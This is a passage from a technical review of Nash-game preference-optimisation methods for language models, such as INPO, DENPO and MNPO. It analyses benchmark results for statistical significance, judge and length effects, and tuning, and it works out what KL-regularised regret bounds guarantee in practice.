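| MNPO | Gemma-2-9B-it | about 60,000 in all | ArmoRM | GPT-5-mini | 56.1 (INPO) | 57.3 |
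| DENPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20,000 a round | Skywork | gpt-4o-mini | 53.7 (INPO) | 58.3 |

The DNO scores date from 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. Without the length adjustment, the 7-billion-parameter DNO model won 24.97% of its comparisons. The Self-Rewarding model, which has 70 billion parameters and labels its own responses, had won 20.44% after the same number of rounds. Rosset and colleagues attribute this gap at least partly to better preference annotations from GPT-4-Turbo. The two models also started from different base models, and GPT-4-Turbo wrote some of the answers in DNO's training pairs. The comparison therefore provides very little evidence about the Nash objective.

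INPO's comparison with iterative DPO is much better controlled. Zhang and colleagues started both methods from the same model and, for each prompt, trained on the best and worst of eight responses. With a pairwise model as labeller, INPO beat iterative DPO by 14.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 8.2 on Arena-Hard. With a reward model as labeller, it led by 9.3 and 10.5. They ran SPPO only with the pairwise model. It scored 32.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and 29.2 on Arena-Hard, where iterative DPO scored 29.6.

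The leads were smaller in a repeat of the experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained on preferences. INPO scored 41.8 on AlpacaEval 2, SPPO 39.2 and iterative DPO 35.4.

The scores are closer together in the MNPO experiments of Wu, Huang and colleagues. The base model scored 50.2, DPO 54.4, SPPO 56.0, INPO 56.1 and MNPO 57.3. The gap between MNPO and INPO was wider on Arena-Hard, at 52.3 against 48.0, and SPPO scored 43.9 there, below the base model. The description of the DPO baseline names the training software but doesn't specify whether DPO received fresh samples in each round. If it didn't, part of its deficit may be unrelated to the loss function.

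### What three training runs can establish

Most of these scores come from one training run per method. Nan and colleagues trained every configuration three times with different random seeds, so their results can be used to check whether a gain is real. All methods used the same prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and generation during training stopped at 512 tokens.

DENPO changes INPO in two ways. An extra term in the loss holds each new policy closer to the previous one, and a second policy, the explorer, supplies one of the two responses in each training pair. The best DENPO setting used a step size eight times INPO's default. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over the three runs.

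| Policy | AlpacaEval 2, gpt-4o-mini | AlpacaEval 2, gpt-4-turbo | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 34.83 | 28.61 | 36.40 | 6.64 |
| XPO | 47.06 ± 1.46 | 40.75 ± 0.59 | 45.33 ± 2.57 | 6.91 ± 0.05 |
| INPO, default | 53.69 ± 0.38 | 45.81 ± 0.52 | 50.83 ± 1.85 | 6.99 ± 0.05 |
| DENPO, best setting | 58.33 ± 1.00 | 47.93 ± 1.49 | 55.10 ± 2.17 | 7.04 ± 0.09 |

The figures after ± describe single runs. To judge a difference between two means, one needs its standard error, which for three runs each is

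$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{3}},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two standard deviations. DENPO's lead over default INPO with gpt-4o-mini as judge is 4.64 points and its standard error is 0.62, a ratio of about 7.5. With gpt-4-turbo the ratio is 2.3, and on Arena-Hard it is 2.6. On MT-Bench the lead is smaller than its standard error.

Two groups of three runs give at most four degrees of freedom, so a lead must be about 2.8 times its standard error to pass the 5% threshold, rather than the usual 2. Only the gpt-4o-mini result passes. The 95% interval for the lead runs from −0.4 to 4.7 points with gpt-4-turbo and from −0.3 to 8.8 on Arena-Hard. With gpt-4-turbo, DENPO's improvement over INPO is 2.12 and its standard deviation is 1.49, although Nan and colleagues write that the standard deviations are substantially smaller than the improvements.

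Even the ratio of 7.5 is somewhat doubtful, because it depends on INPO's very small standard deviation of 0.38. That estimate comes from only three runs, so the true value could be anywhere between about 0.2 and 2.4. INPO's standard deviation was at least 2.4 at the three other step sizes tested, and using 2.4 in the formula reduces the ratio to 3.1.

DENPO's reported scores come from the best of four settings, chosen on the same benchmarks. If all four settings were equally good, picking the highest mean would still inflate DENPO's score by about 0.8 points with gpt-4-turbo and 1.4 on Arena-Hard. The four settings did differ, and INPO's default was also the best of its four settings on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, so some of this inflation cancels out. Still, at INPO's default step size, DENPO scored slightly below INPO on all four measures.

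INPO's lead over XPO is better supported. It is 6.6 points with gpt-4o-mini (ratio 7.6), 5.1 with gpt-4-turbo (11.1) and 5.5 on Arena-Hard (3.0). All three ratios pass the threshold, though Arena-Hard's does so narrowly. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the lead, which is the relevant comparison for asking why game-based methods beat reward-based ones.

### The benchmark is a sample too

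Repeating the training leaves the benchmark's prompts unchanged. A different set of 805 prompts would give different win rates, and for a win rate $p$ on $n$ prompts the standard error is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error of a win rate, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, is 1.8 percentage points at $p=0.5$ and $n=805$. This formula treats every comparison as a clean win or loss, but AlpacaEval 2 weights each comparison by the judge's confidence, so the true standard error is usually somewhat lower.

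The standard error of the difference between two policies' average scores could reach 2.5 points if their results on individual prompts were unrelated. The results are usually related, since both policies tend to score poorly on the same prompts. The correct standard error is the standard deviation of the per-prompt score differences, divided by $\sqrt n$. If that standard deviation were 0.4, the standard error would be 1.4 points. This calculation requires scores for individual prompts, which a table of averages doesn't include.

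If we take the pessimistic figure of 2.5 points and add the variation between runs, DENPO's lead over INPO with gpt-4o-mini falls to 1.8 standard errors. INPO's lead over XPO is still 2.5 standard errors.

The same arithmetic helps in judging papers that report one run. Suppose that INPO and iterative DPO each had a standard deviation of 3.1 points between runs, the largest that Nan and colleagues found on AlpacaEval 2. INPO's 14.1-point lead in the original experiment would then be 2.8 standard errors, and its 6.4-point lead on Llama-3-8B-Instruct would be 1.3, including the error from sampling prompts. Neither calculation accounts for differences in tuning.

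Reported error bars also need checking. Wu, Huang and colleagues give standard deviations over three runs, some as low as 0.06 points, but they also give one for the base model, which nobody retrained. This suggests that the three runs repeated the evaluation and not the training. If so, the error bars measure how consistently a judge scores one trained model and leave out the larger variation between training runs.

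Results on small academic tests are the easiest to overread. Among methods that don't use multiple reward models, only MNPO scored above zero on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. Its score was 3.33%, which is one correct answer.

### Length

Judges tend to prefer longer answers, and preference training makes answers longer. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for this by estimating what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. Rosset and colleagues report DNO's win rates with and without this correction, along with answer lengths, which shows how much difference the correction makes.

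Over three rounds, the average DNO answer grew from 1,174 to 2,228 characters. The raw win rate rose by 18.0 points and the length-adjusted rate by 11.8, so about a third of the apparent gain came from length. The adjustment also reduced DNO's lead over offline DPO, which wrote shorter answers, from 6.8 points to 3.1. In an experiment with ten times as much data, the first round more than doubled the length of answers. It raised the raw win rate from 7.0% to 10.7%, but the adjusted rate fell from 10.8% to 9.0%. Rosset and colleagues regard such a jump in length as computation wasted on a spurious signal.

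Length does not explain DNO's advantage over the Self-Rewarding model, though, whose answers were longer still at 2,552 characters.

The newer papers report length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 but plain win rates on Arena-Hard, and their score tables omit answer lengths. MNPO leads INPO by 1.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 4.2 on Arena-Hard. The larger lead on Arena-Hard could come from longer answers or from a real advantage on its harder, more technical prompts, and readers can't tell which without the lengths.

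### Judges

In the DNO experiments, GPT-4-Turbo labelled the training pairs, wrote the teacher's answers, judged the benchmark and supplied the answers the policy was compared with. A policy could therefore raise its win rate by learning GPT-4-Turbo's particular preferences. Fine-tuning on GPT-4-Turbo's answers without comparisons raised the raw win rate only from 7.0% to 8.0%, so copying the teacher's style does not explain the gain by itself. But the gain was narrow. After six rounds of the larger experiment, the raw win rate reached 34.4%, while the score on MT-Bench, an 80-question test in which a language model grades answers on a scale of 1 to 10, rose only from 6.88 to 6.97.

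Later experiments separate the labeller from the judge, which removes the most obvious overlap. The choice of judge still affects the size of the leads. Nan and colleagues found that DENPO's lead over INPO fell from 4.6 points to 2.1 when gpt-4-turbo replaced gpt-4o-mini as judge. Wu, Huang and colleagues scored their models with three judges, apparently on AlpacaEval 2, since the GPT-5-mini scores match their main results there.

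| Judge | DPO | INPO | MNPO | INPO's lead over DPO | MNPO's lead over INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106-preview | 48.3 | 49.3 | 54.1 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.9 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.0 | 56.2 | 57.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

All three judges ranked the methods in the same order. With the oldest judge, INPO barely improved on DPO and most of the progress came from MNPO, but with the two newer judges, most of it came from INPO and MNPO added little. A researcher trying to explain MNPO's advantage would be explaining an effect of 5 points or 1 point, depending on the judge.

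Changing the labeller can matter just as much. In the version of MNPO that gives each policy its own reward model, the policy paired with Athene scored 59.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and the one paired with Skywork scored 56.0. That 3.6-point gap is three times MNPO's lead over INPO in the main results. On MT-Bench, the Skywork policy scored higher, with 7.40 against 7.07 for the Athene policy.

Absolute scores are even less comparable between papers. Before any further training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 24.8 on AlpacaEval 2 in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, and 28.6 or 34.8 in Nan and colleagues', depending on the judge. High scores also don't imply general ability. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 50.2% before further training, while Llama-3.3-70B scored only 29.4%. INPO's 8-billion-parameter model scored 42.6 on AlpacaEval 2, above Claude 3 Opus at 40.5,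 but only 37.8 on Arena-Hard, where Claude scored 60.4.

The methods hardly differ on tests with fixed answers, which don't need a judge. Zhang and colleagues averaged six such tests for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and got 57.8 for the base model, 57.2 after iterative DPO and 57.9 after INPO. Preference training targets the style and helpfulness of answers more than knowledge, so a flat result doesn't refute the gain in chat scores. But almost all the evidence for that gain comes from language-model judges.

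### Tuning and compute

Zhang and colleagues tried five step sizes for INPO but followed the public implementations for iterative DPO and SPPO. Their report doesn't show how the baselines would have performed with the same search. Step size can matter a lot: in the experiments of Nan and colleagues, an eightfold increase lowered INPO's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 53.7 to 30.2, a larger change than any gap between algorithms in this section. Nan and colleagues swept the step size for INPO and DENPO but report a single configuration of XPO. INPO's lead over XPO is statistically solid, but it may partly reflect poor tuning of XPO.

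MNPO's developers tuned their method by searching over six values for each of two weights on past policies and five values of its step-size setting. They ran INPO with the settings from the original INPO paper, whose experiments used Llama models. They also report that the best settings differ between base models, so settings chosen for Llama are unlikely to be the best for Gemma. MNPO's lead is only 1.2 points, which the difference in tuning could explain.

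Compute is easier to measure, but the answer depends on which resource is measured. The experiments of Nan and colleagues used the following resources per round on eight H100 graphics processors.

| Method | GPU-hours | Tokens generated | Optimiser steps | Responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | 12.5 | 100 million | 217 | 16 |
| INPO | 7.2 | 54 million | 109 | 8 |
| DENPO | 15.9 | 68 million | 311 | 8 |

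DENPO uses more than twice INPO's GPU-hours because it trains two policies, but it needs only 8 preference comparisons per prompt, against INPO's 10. After two rounds and 320,000 comparisons, it had passed the scores that INPO reached on all four measures after three rounds and 600,000 comparisons. With human labellers, the smaller number of labels could outweigh the extra GPU time.

Nan and colleagues claim an advantage at matched compute. When compute is measured in GPU-hours, the claim depends on a single training run that continued INPO to six rounds, using 45.9 GPU-hours against DENPO's 47.9 for three. INPO got worse with the extra training and finished at 45.6 on AlpacaEval 2 with gpt-4o-mini as judge, while DENPO reached 57.9. Few developers would ship that final checkpoint, however, and the best INPO checkpoint of the six scored 54.0. With gpt-4-turbo as judge, DENPO's lead over that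 checkpoint was only 1.2 points. More rounds were evidently a poor use of INPO's additional compute, and the experiment didn't test alternatives such as sampling more responses per prompt or searching more finely over step sizes.

The choice of checkpoint affects even the main comparison. INPO's mean on Arena-Hard was 52.4 after two rounds and 50.8 after three. DENPO's lead is 4.3 points over the three-round checkpoint and 2.7 points over the two-round one.

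### Do rankings survive a change of recipe?

A decisive study would run all the algorithms on several base models, with the same data and an equal tuning budget for each algorithm. The comparisons above do not meet that standard, but three of them include DPO, SPPO and INPO, and each of the three uses a different base model. The next table gives AlpacaEval 2 scores first and Arena-Hard scores second.

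| Comparison | DPO | SPPO | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 28.5 / 29.6 | 32.8 / 29.2 | 42.6 / 37.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 35.4 / 37.1 | 39.2 / 37.9 | 41.8 / 42.5 |
| Wu, Huang and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B-it | 54.4 / 45.6 | 56.0 / 43.9 | 56.1 / 48.0 |

INPO ranks first every time. On AlpacaEval 2 the rest of the ranking also stays the same, though SPPO and INPO are practically tied on Gemma. On Arena-Hard, SPPO and DPO swap ranks. INPO's lead over DPO is far less stable than the ranking. On AlpacaEval 2 it falls from 14.1 points to 6.4 and then 1.7. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model with earlier preference training has less left to gain. That would fit the decline, but the judge, labeller and tuning also changed between the first and last rows.

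In each paper, the developers' own method gets the top score. The most useful results are therefore from other groups that ran INPO as a baseline, because they had no stake in making it look good. INPO beat DPO in experiments by Wu, Huang and colleagues, and it beat XPO in experiments by Nan and colleagues. But both groups were building on INPO, and may have implemented it with more care than the reward-based alternatives.

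## Calculating what a regret bound promises

INPO's lead over reward-based methods is probably real, though its size varies widely between experiments. Regret bounds are a natural candidate explanation because they relate a learner's performance to the number of comparisons it has received. To apply one to a particular training run, a reader needs to know what quantity the theorem bounds, which algorithm it covers, what assumptions it makes and what its constants are.

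Papers use similar names for different quantities. In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues call the regret of a single policy its "dual gap", which is half of the duality gap that Nan and colleagues use. The theorem for ENPO applies to the best policy of the whole run, which a developer would still have to identify.

The reference policy's regret is a simple benchmark for the size of a bound. This policy has no KL penalty, and at worst an opponent beats it every time, so its regret in the preference game is at most one half per round, or $T/2$ over $T$ rounds. A bound larger than $T/2$ therefore guarantees less than not training the model. In reward-based training with rewards between 0 and 1, the corresponding figure is $T$.

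A bound on total regret also implies how many samples are enough to find a good policy. If $T$ rounds produce a total regret of $R$, a policy picked at random from those rounds has an expected regret of $R/T$. Reducing this average to $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds if $R$ grows like $\sqrt T$, and about $1/\varepsilon$ if it grows like $\log T$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 10,000 rounds and 100 rounds respectively, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

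### From √T to log T

Without a KL penalty, √T regret and $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples are the best rates an algorithm can guarantee on every problem. The first analysis of online learning in the regularised preference game only matched these rates. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) proved a sample complexity of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, which implies √T regret, as Wu and colleagues point out. Their algorithm explores optimistically, deliberately trying responses it knows little about. It draws one response from the policy that looks best so far and the other from an "enhancer" policy, built to make the outcome of the comparison as uncertain as possible.

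In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024), Zhao, Ye and colleagues showed that the penalty allows faster learning. For labels that rate single responses, a simple algorithm that samples in two stages needs a number of samples of order

$$\max\Big(\frac{D^2}{\beta^2},\ \frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon}\Big)\log N,$$

where $N$ measures the number of candidate reward functions and $D$ is a coverage coefficient of the reference policy. They extend the analysis to preference labels. At β = 0.0025 and ε = 0.01, the term with the new rate is 40,000, and the coverage term is 160,000 times $D^2$. The faster rate affects the total only at higher accuracy, unless $D$ is below one half.

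Two papers from 2025 obtained the faster rates in other settings. Zhao, Ye and colleagues proved logarithmic regret for online learning in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their algorithm adds a bonus to uncertain reward estimates, and its regret is at most $4/\beta$ times the sum of the squared bonuses. For offline data, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) reached a sample complexity of $1/\varepsilon$ with pessimism, which lowers uncertain estimates. According to Wu and colleagues, the offline result requires the data to cover only the optimal policy. Both results assume that a reward exists.

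Wu and colleagues then proved logarithmic regret and $1/\varepsilon$ sample complexity for general preferences, without a bonus or a pessimistic correction. After each label, their online algorithm refits the preference model to all the data by maximum likelihood, then uses the fitted model's Nash policy as its next policy.

### How the penalty makes greedy sampling work

Wu and colleagues rely on two effects of the KL penalty. One is that no candidate for the optimal policy can be very far from the reference policy. Each candidate has the form

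$$\pi_f(y)\propto\pi_{\rm ref}(y)\,\exp\big(f(y)/\beta\big),\qquad 0\le f(y)\le 1,$$

where $f(y)$ is the reward of $y$ or, in the game, its probability of beating the Nash policy. The weight $\exp(f/\beta)$ lies between 1 and $\exp(1/\beta)$. So does the normalising constant, which is an average of the weights. It follows that

$$e^{-1/\beta}\le\frac{\pi_f(y)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y)}\le e^{1/\beta}.$$

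In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best policy may always choose the same action, and the ratio between the probabilities that two candidate policies give an action can be infinite. Here, every candidate policy gives some probability to every response that the reference policy can produce. A greedy learner therefore keeps collecting some evidence about all of those responses, even without an exploration bonus.

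In the game, $f$ lies between 0 and 1 because it is a probability, but for the Bradley-Terry model this range is an assumption about the reward. The assumption is restrictive because a reward difference of at most 1 means that no response can beat another more than 73% of the time. Win probabilities of 99% require a reward range of 4.6, and the limit on the ratio then becomes $\exp(4.6/\beta)$.

The other effect is that small estimation errors do much less damage. If the learner uses an estimate $\hat f$ in place of the true $f$, its regret is at most

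$$\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(y)-f(y))^2\big],$$

where the average is over a policy of the same form, built from a mixture of $\hat f$ and $f$.

Suppose two responses, A and B, are equally likely under the reference policy and have true values of 0.51 and 0.49, but the learner swaps these values, so each estimate is off by 0.02. Without a penalty, the learner always answers B and loses 0.02. With β = 1, it chooses A 49.5% of the time instead of the optimal 50.5%, and its regret is only 0.0002. If the errors and the true difference are both half as large, the loss without a penalty halves, but the regret at β = 1 falls to a quarter.

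At β = 0.0025 the advantage disappears. The optimal policy chooses A 99.97% of the time, the learner chooses it 0.03% of the time, and the regret is again almost exactly 0.02. If every estimate is off by $e$, the regret is at most $2e$ regardless of the penalty, so the squared bound improves on this only when $e$ is below 2β, which is 0.005 here. Estimating a single win rate that precisely takes about 38,000 comparisons.

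Total regret grows more slowly if it sums squared errors instead of the errors themselves. After $t$ comparisons, a typical error is proportional to $1/\sqrt t$, and the sum of these errors over $T$ rounds grows like $\sqrt T$. A typical squared error is proportional to $1/t$, and the sum grows like $\log T$.

The proof for the game needs an extra step, because the learned policy's worst opponent in the true game differs from its opponent in the estimated game. Wu and colleagues show that this difference is proportional to the estimation error. But they measure all errors under the reference policy, and each conversion from one policy to another introduces a factor of $\exp(1/\beta)$. The bound on the difference between opponents contains $\exp(4/\beta)$, which becomes $\exp(8/\beta)$ when squared.

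### The theorem and the eluder dimension

The online theorem of Wu and colleagues for general preferences has the form

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=O\big(e^{1/\beta}\,d\,\log(NT/\delta)\big).$$

The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $N$ is the number of preference functions the learner considers, one of which must be exactly right. Their theorem for the Bradley-Terry model has the same form, with reward functions in place of preference functions.

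The remaining quantity, $d$, is the eluder dimension. It measures how often a new comparison can be informative to a learner who already has data on the earlier ones. Let $z_t$ stand for the prompt and the two responses in round $t$. Then

$$d=\sup_{z_1,\dots,z_T}\sum_{t=1}^T\min\Big\{1,\ \sup_{P_1,P_2}\frac{(P_1(z_t)-P_2(z_t))^2}{\lambda+\sum_{s<t}(P_1(z_s)-P_2(z_s))^2}\Big\},$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are any two candidate functions and λ is a positive constant. A comparison adds nearly 1 to the sum if two candidates that agree on all the earlier comparisons disagree strongly on this one. It adds almost nothing if the earlier data already settle the answer. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2022) puts the intuition in terms of sets: the eluder dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which agreement between functions forces them to agree everywhere.

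Osband and Van Roy prove in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) that, for a finite set of inputs, the eluder dimension $d$ is at most the number of inputs. It equals that number when the value at one input gives no information about the others. With $10^{50}$ possible responses, a separate preference probability for each pair would make $d$ about $5\times10^{99}$ for a single prompt. For linear functions, $d$ is proportional to the number of features, up to logarithmic factors. A moderate $d$ therefore depends on a strong assumption about how comparisons generalise to unseen responses.

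Wu and colleagues tested their algorithm in simulations with six fixed responses and prompts represented by five random numbers. They set β to 1 and ran each experiment five times. For the Bradley-Terry model, they compared greedy sampling with two sizes of exploration bonus. For general preferences, they considered the enhancer policy of Ye and colleagues too hard to compute, so they chose the second response by a tournament among one or three samples from the current policy. The one-sample version is the baseline, which draws both responses from the current policy without any selection.

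Regret grew at a similar rate under all these methods. Greedy sampling ended with slightly higher regret, which fits its larger constant, and it also converged at β = 1/2 and β = 1/3. The ratio to the reference policy is at most 2.7 at β = 1 and 20 at β = 1/3, so these runs did not test the case where $\exp(1/\beta)$ is large.

### The calculation at β = 0.0025

In the experiments of Nan and colleagues, the default INPO run used β = 0.0025. At that value,

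$$e^{1/\beta}=e^{400}\approx5\times10^{173}.$$

The run used 600,000 comparisons, so the untrained benchmark is a regret of 300,000. Even if $d$ and the logarithm were both 1, the theorem's bound would stay above $T/2$ until $T$ passed $10^{174}$.

The bound of $10^{173}$ is still correct. No policy that the greedy algorithm can produce has a regret above 1.5, so the total regret over 600,000 rounds is at most 900,000. But we can work out this much smaller limit without the theorem. The large bound also doesn't imply that training should fail, because an upper bound on regret doesn't limit how well an algorithm can do.

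The improvement from √T to log T also reverses at this setting. According to Nan and colleagues, the √T bound implied by Ye and colleagues' work does not depend exponentially on 1/β. If all other constants were equal, $e^{1/\beta}\log T$ would become smaller than $\sqrt T$ after about 200 rounds at β = 1, 300 billion rounds at β = 0.1, and $10^{353}$ rounds at β = 0.0025.

The proof gives an even larger constant than the theorem. The last line of the general-preference proof multiplies $d\log(NT/\delta)$ by

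$$\frac{4}{\beta}e^{3/\beta}\Big(\frac{4}{\beta^2}e^{6/\beta}+1\Big),$$

which grows like $\exp(9/\beta)$. This is about 130,000 at β = 1, the value in the simulations, and about $3\times10^{1572}$ at β = 0.0025. Wu and colleagues state that their theorems focus on the growth with $T$, and they leave open whether the exponential factors are necessary for greedy sampling.

For the Bradley-Terry model, the constant in the proof grows like $\exp(2/\beta)$ if rewards lie between 0 and 1. This is smaller than the constant for the game, but the difference depends on the assumed reward range, so it doesn't show that games are harder to learn. With a range of 4.6, the same ratio argument would give $\exp(9.2/\beta)$, slightly worse than the constant for the game. Neither calculation gives a reason to expect INPO to beat a reward-based method.

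### What a measured KL divergence adds

The factor $\exp(1/\beta)$ is a ceiling on the ratio between a policy and the reference policy, and a trained policy may stay far below it. For INPO, the limited number of rounds already lowers the ceiling. The default step size was about 133, and β times the step size was one third. Starting from the reference policy, three exact updates could change the logarithm of a response's probability by at most

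$$133\Big(1+\frac23+\frac49\Big)\approx281.$$

The ratio is therefore at most about $10^{122}$. Training was much gentler than an exact update, with 109 optimiser steps per round at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$.

A developer can estimate the actual KL divergence by sampling responses from the trained policy and averaging the difference between their log-probabilities under the trained and reference models. Nan and colleagues do not report it, so suppose it was 20. The geometric mean of the ratio between a response's probabilities under the two models would then be $e^{20}$, or about 500 million. For a response of 400 tokens, this is equivalent to raising each token's probability by about 5%. At most about a fifth of the policy's responses could have a ratio above $e^{100}$, because otherwise the average log-ratio would exceed 20.

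If a program draws eight responses and returns the best, no response can become more than eight times as likely as before. If three training rounds each only taught the policy to imitate this procedure, no response could become more than 8³ = 512 times as likely. The training loss may change the policy more than imitation would, so 512 is only a guide to the scale.

The guarantee would be uninformative even with such a modest ratio. In the Bradley-Terry proof, the factor $\exp(2/\beta)$ stands for the largest ratio between the current policy and an intermediate policy on the way to the optimum. Replacing it with 512 turns the constant into $4e\times400\times512$, or about 2.2 million. Even with $d$ and the logarithm equal to 1, that is above the benchmark for reward-based training, which is 600,000 here.

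A small measured divergence also has two possible explanations. The optimum may be close to the reference policy, or the learner may have missed excellent responses that the reference policy almost never produces. The optimum itself can be much further away. The Nash policy is its own best reply, so switching to the reference policy cannot improve its payoff, and this implies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\rm ref})\le\frac{\frac12-P(\pi_{\rm ref}\succ\pi^*)}{\beta}.$$

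If the reference policy won 20% of its comparisons with the Nash policy, the limit at β = 0.0025 would be 120. A developer cannot determine from the trained policy's divergence how much of that distance remains.

### Bounds with a different price

Other analyses remove either the eluder dimension or the exponential factor, at some cost. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, removed the eluder dimension. For labels that rate a single response, they prove that greedy sampling has regret of order

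$$\frac1\beta\,e^{2/\beta}\log T\,\log(NT/\delta),$$

and they extend the approach to preference labels. Any two candidate policies differ by a factor of at most $\exp(2/\beta)$ on any response, so data from the earlier policies cover all the later ones. The exponential factor takes over the work of the eluder dimension.

Wang and colleagues find that greedy sampling has the smaller bound when regularisation is strong, but optimistic exploration does as regularisation weakens. If the optimistic bound is $d/\beta$ times the same $\log(NT/\delta)$, with $d$ = 1,000 and 600,000 comparisons, the greedy bound is smaller only for β above about 0.46. At β = 0.0025, $d$ would have to exceed $10^{348}$ for the greedy bound to be smaller.

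BENPO, a theoretical algorithm from Nan and colleagues, keeps the eluder dimension and removes the exponential. In each round it fits a preference model, computes the Nash policy for that model, and samples one response from the policy. It then searches all possible responses for an opponent whose result against the sampled response is most uncertain. The learner collects data on the worst opponents directly, so the proof has no need to convert errors from one policy to another. The bound is

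$$\sum_{t=1}^T\mathrm{gap}(\pi_t)\le O\Big(\frac{d\,\log(TN/\delta)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The appendix states the same result with an additional factor of $\log T$.

The table compares how the bounds depend on β. It includes explicit constants where the proofs give them, and omits the eluder dimension and logarithms in every row. The BENPO figure is for the sum of duality gaps, which is twice the regret.

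| Bound | Factor | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, general preferences, theorem | $e^{1/\beta}$ | 2.7 | 22,000 | $5\times10^{173}$ |
| The same, constant in the proof | about $16\beta^{-3}e^{9/\beta}$ | 130,000 | $2\times10^{43}$ | $3\times10^{1572}$ |
| Wu and colleagues, Bradley-Terry, constant in the proof | $4\beta^{-1}e^{2/\beta+1}$ | 80 | $5\times10^{10}$ | $10^{351}$ |
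| Wang and colleagues, rated responses | $\beta^{-1}e^{2/\beta}$ | 7.4 | $5\times10^{9}$ | $10^{350}$ |
| BENPO, constant in the proof | $32/\beta$ | 32 | 320 | 12,800 |

BENPO's bound can be informative at β = 0.0025 if the preference problem is small. With a million candidate functions, $d$ = 10 and a failure probability of 5%, the bound drops below the untrained benchmark at about 4.3 million comparisons. It guarantees an average duality gap of 0.1 after about 46 million comparisons, which a reward model could label.

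BENPO is hard to compute because it needs a minimax oracle, a subroutine that returns the exact equilibrium of the estimated game, and a search over every possible response and every pair of candidate models. Nan and colleagues note that all existing algorithms with logarithmic regret for these games rely on minimax oracles, including the greedy algorithm of Wu and colleagues. In their simulations, Wu and colleagues approximated the oracle by repeatedly replacing the policy with its best reply to itself, which converged with six responses and β = 1. For the three-response cycle at the start of this report, the same iteration converges to the equal mix only when β is above about 0.23. Below that, it moves away from the equilibrium, so weak regularisation makes the game harder to solve as well as harder to learn.

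ENPO also avoids the exponential factor and needs no minimax oracle, but its bound has large constants. At β = 0.0025, with the most favourable values for the other quantities, the bound is about 27 million times √T and falls below the untrained benchmark only after about $3\times10^{15}$ rounds. The theorem fixes the step size at about 0.005, whereas the DENPO runs used one of at least 133.

Lee and colleagues take another approach and assume a particular structure for the preferences. Each response has $p$ known features, collected in a vector φ, and the probability that one response beats another is

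$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\mu\big(\phi_1^\top\Theta\,\phi_2\big),$$

where μ is a fixed increasing function, such as the logistic function, and Θ is an unknown matrix. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of the expression in brackets, which turns a win probability of 0.7 into 0.3. The model allows cycles. For greedy sampling, the regret is at most of the order of the smaller of

$$\frac{p^4(\log T)^2}{\beta\,C_{\min}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{p^2\sqrt T}{\sqrt{C_{\min}}},$$

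where $C_{\min}$ is larger when the available responses vary more evenly across the features.

The result holds for any strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Logarithmic regret therefore does not depend on the exponential form of the KL solution. Lee and colleagues use only this curvature and the symmetry of the game to bound the regret of a greedy policy by the squared error in Θ.

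The stated rate contains $1/\beta$ but no exponential, yet Nan and colleagues say that an $\exp(1/\beta)$ dependence remains when the penalty is the KL divergence. That dependence could plausibly come from coverage, since a greedy policy can reduce a response's probability by that factor and so collect little data on some features.

Even without the exponential, the logarithmic rate would be irrelevant to the INPO run. With ten features, $C_{\min}$ = 0.1 and the hidden constants set to 1, the $(\log T)^2$ expression is about 7 billion at 600,000 comparisons. The $\sqrt{T}$ expression is about 245,000, just below the untrained benchmark of 300,000. The $(\log T)^2$ expression becomes smaller than the $\sqrt{T}$ expression only after about $3\times10^{16}$ comparisons.

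### Where the assumptions differ from practice

The theorems of Wu and colleagues and the BENPO theorem assume a finite list of candidate preference functions that includes the true one. Researchers can extend such results to infinite classes by counting only functions that differ by more than a small amount, but for a neural network that count may be enormous. Nan and colleagues used a reward model with 8 billion parameters as the labeller in their experiments. If each parameter takes 16 bits, the number of possible settings is $2^{128\text{ billion}}$, and its natural logarithm is about 89 billion. With this count, even BENPO's guarantee is uninformative after 600,000 comparisons. Many settings behave almost identically, so the relevant count may be far smaller, but a developer would have to show that before using the bound.

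The requirement that one candidate be exactly right can also fail. Wu and colleagues' Bradley-Terry theorem allows no win probability above 73%, so it does not cover a reward model that always labels the higher-scoring response as the winner.

The greedy theorem also assumes exact optimisation. The greedy algorithm must find the best fit and the exact equilibrium after every comparison, whereas INPO stops each of its three rounds after a fixed number of gradient steps. A regret bound for INPO would need a term for the resulting errors, which the greedy theorem lacks.

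The greedy algorithm also draws half of its responses from the reference policy, whereas INPO draws none. The greedy algorithm's proof uses these reference responses to control the errors against every possible opponent.

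## Checking whether the worst case arises

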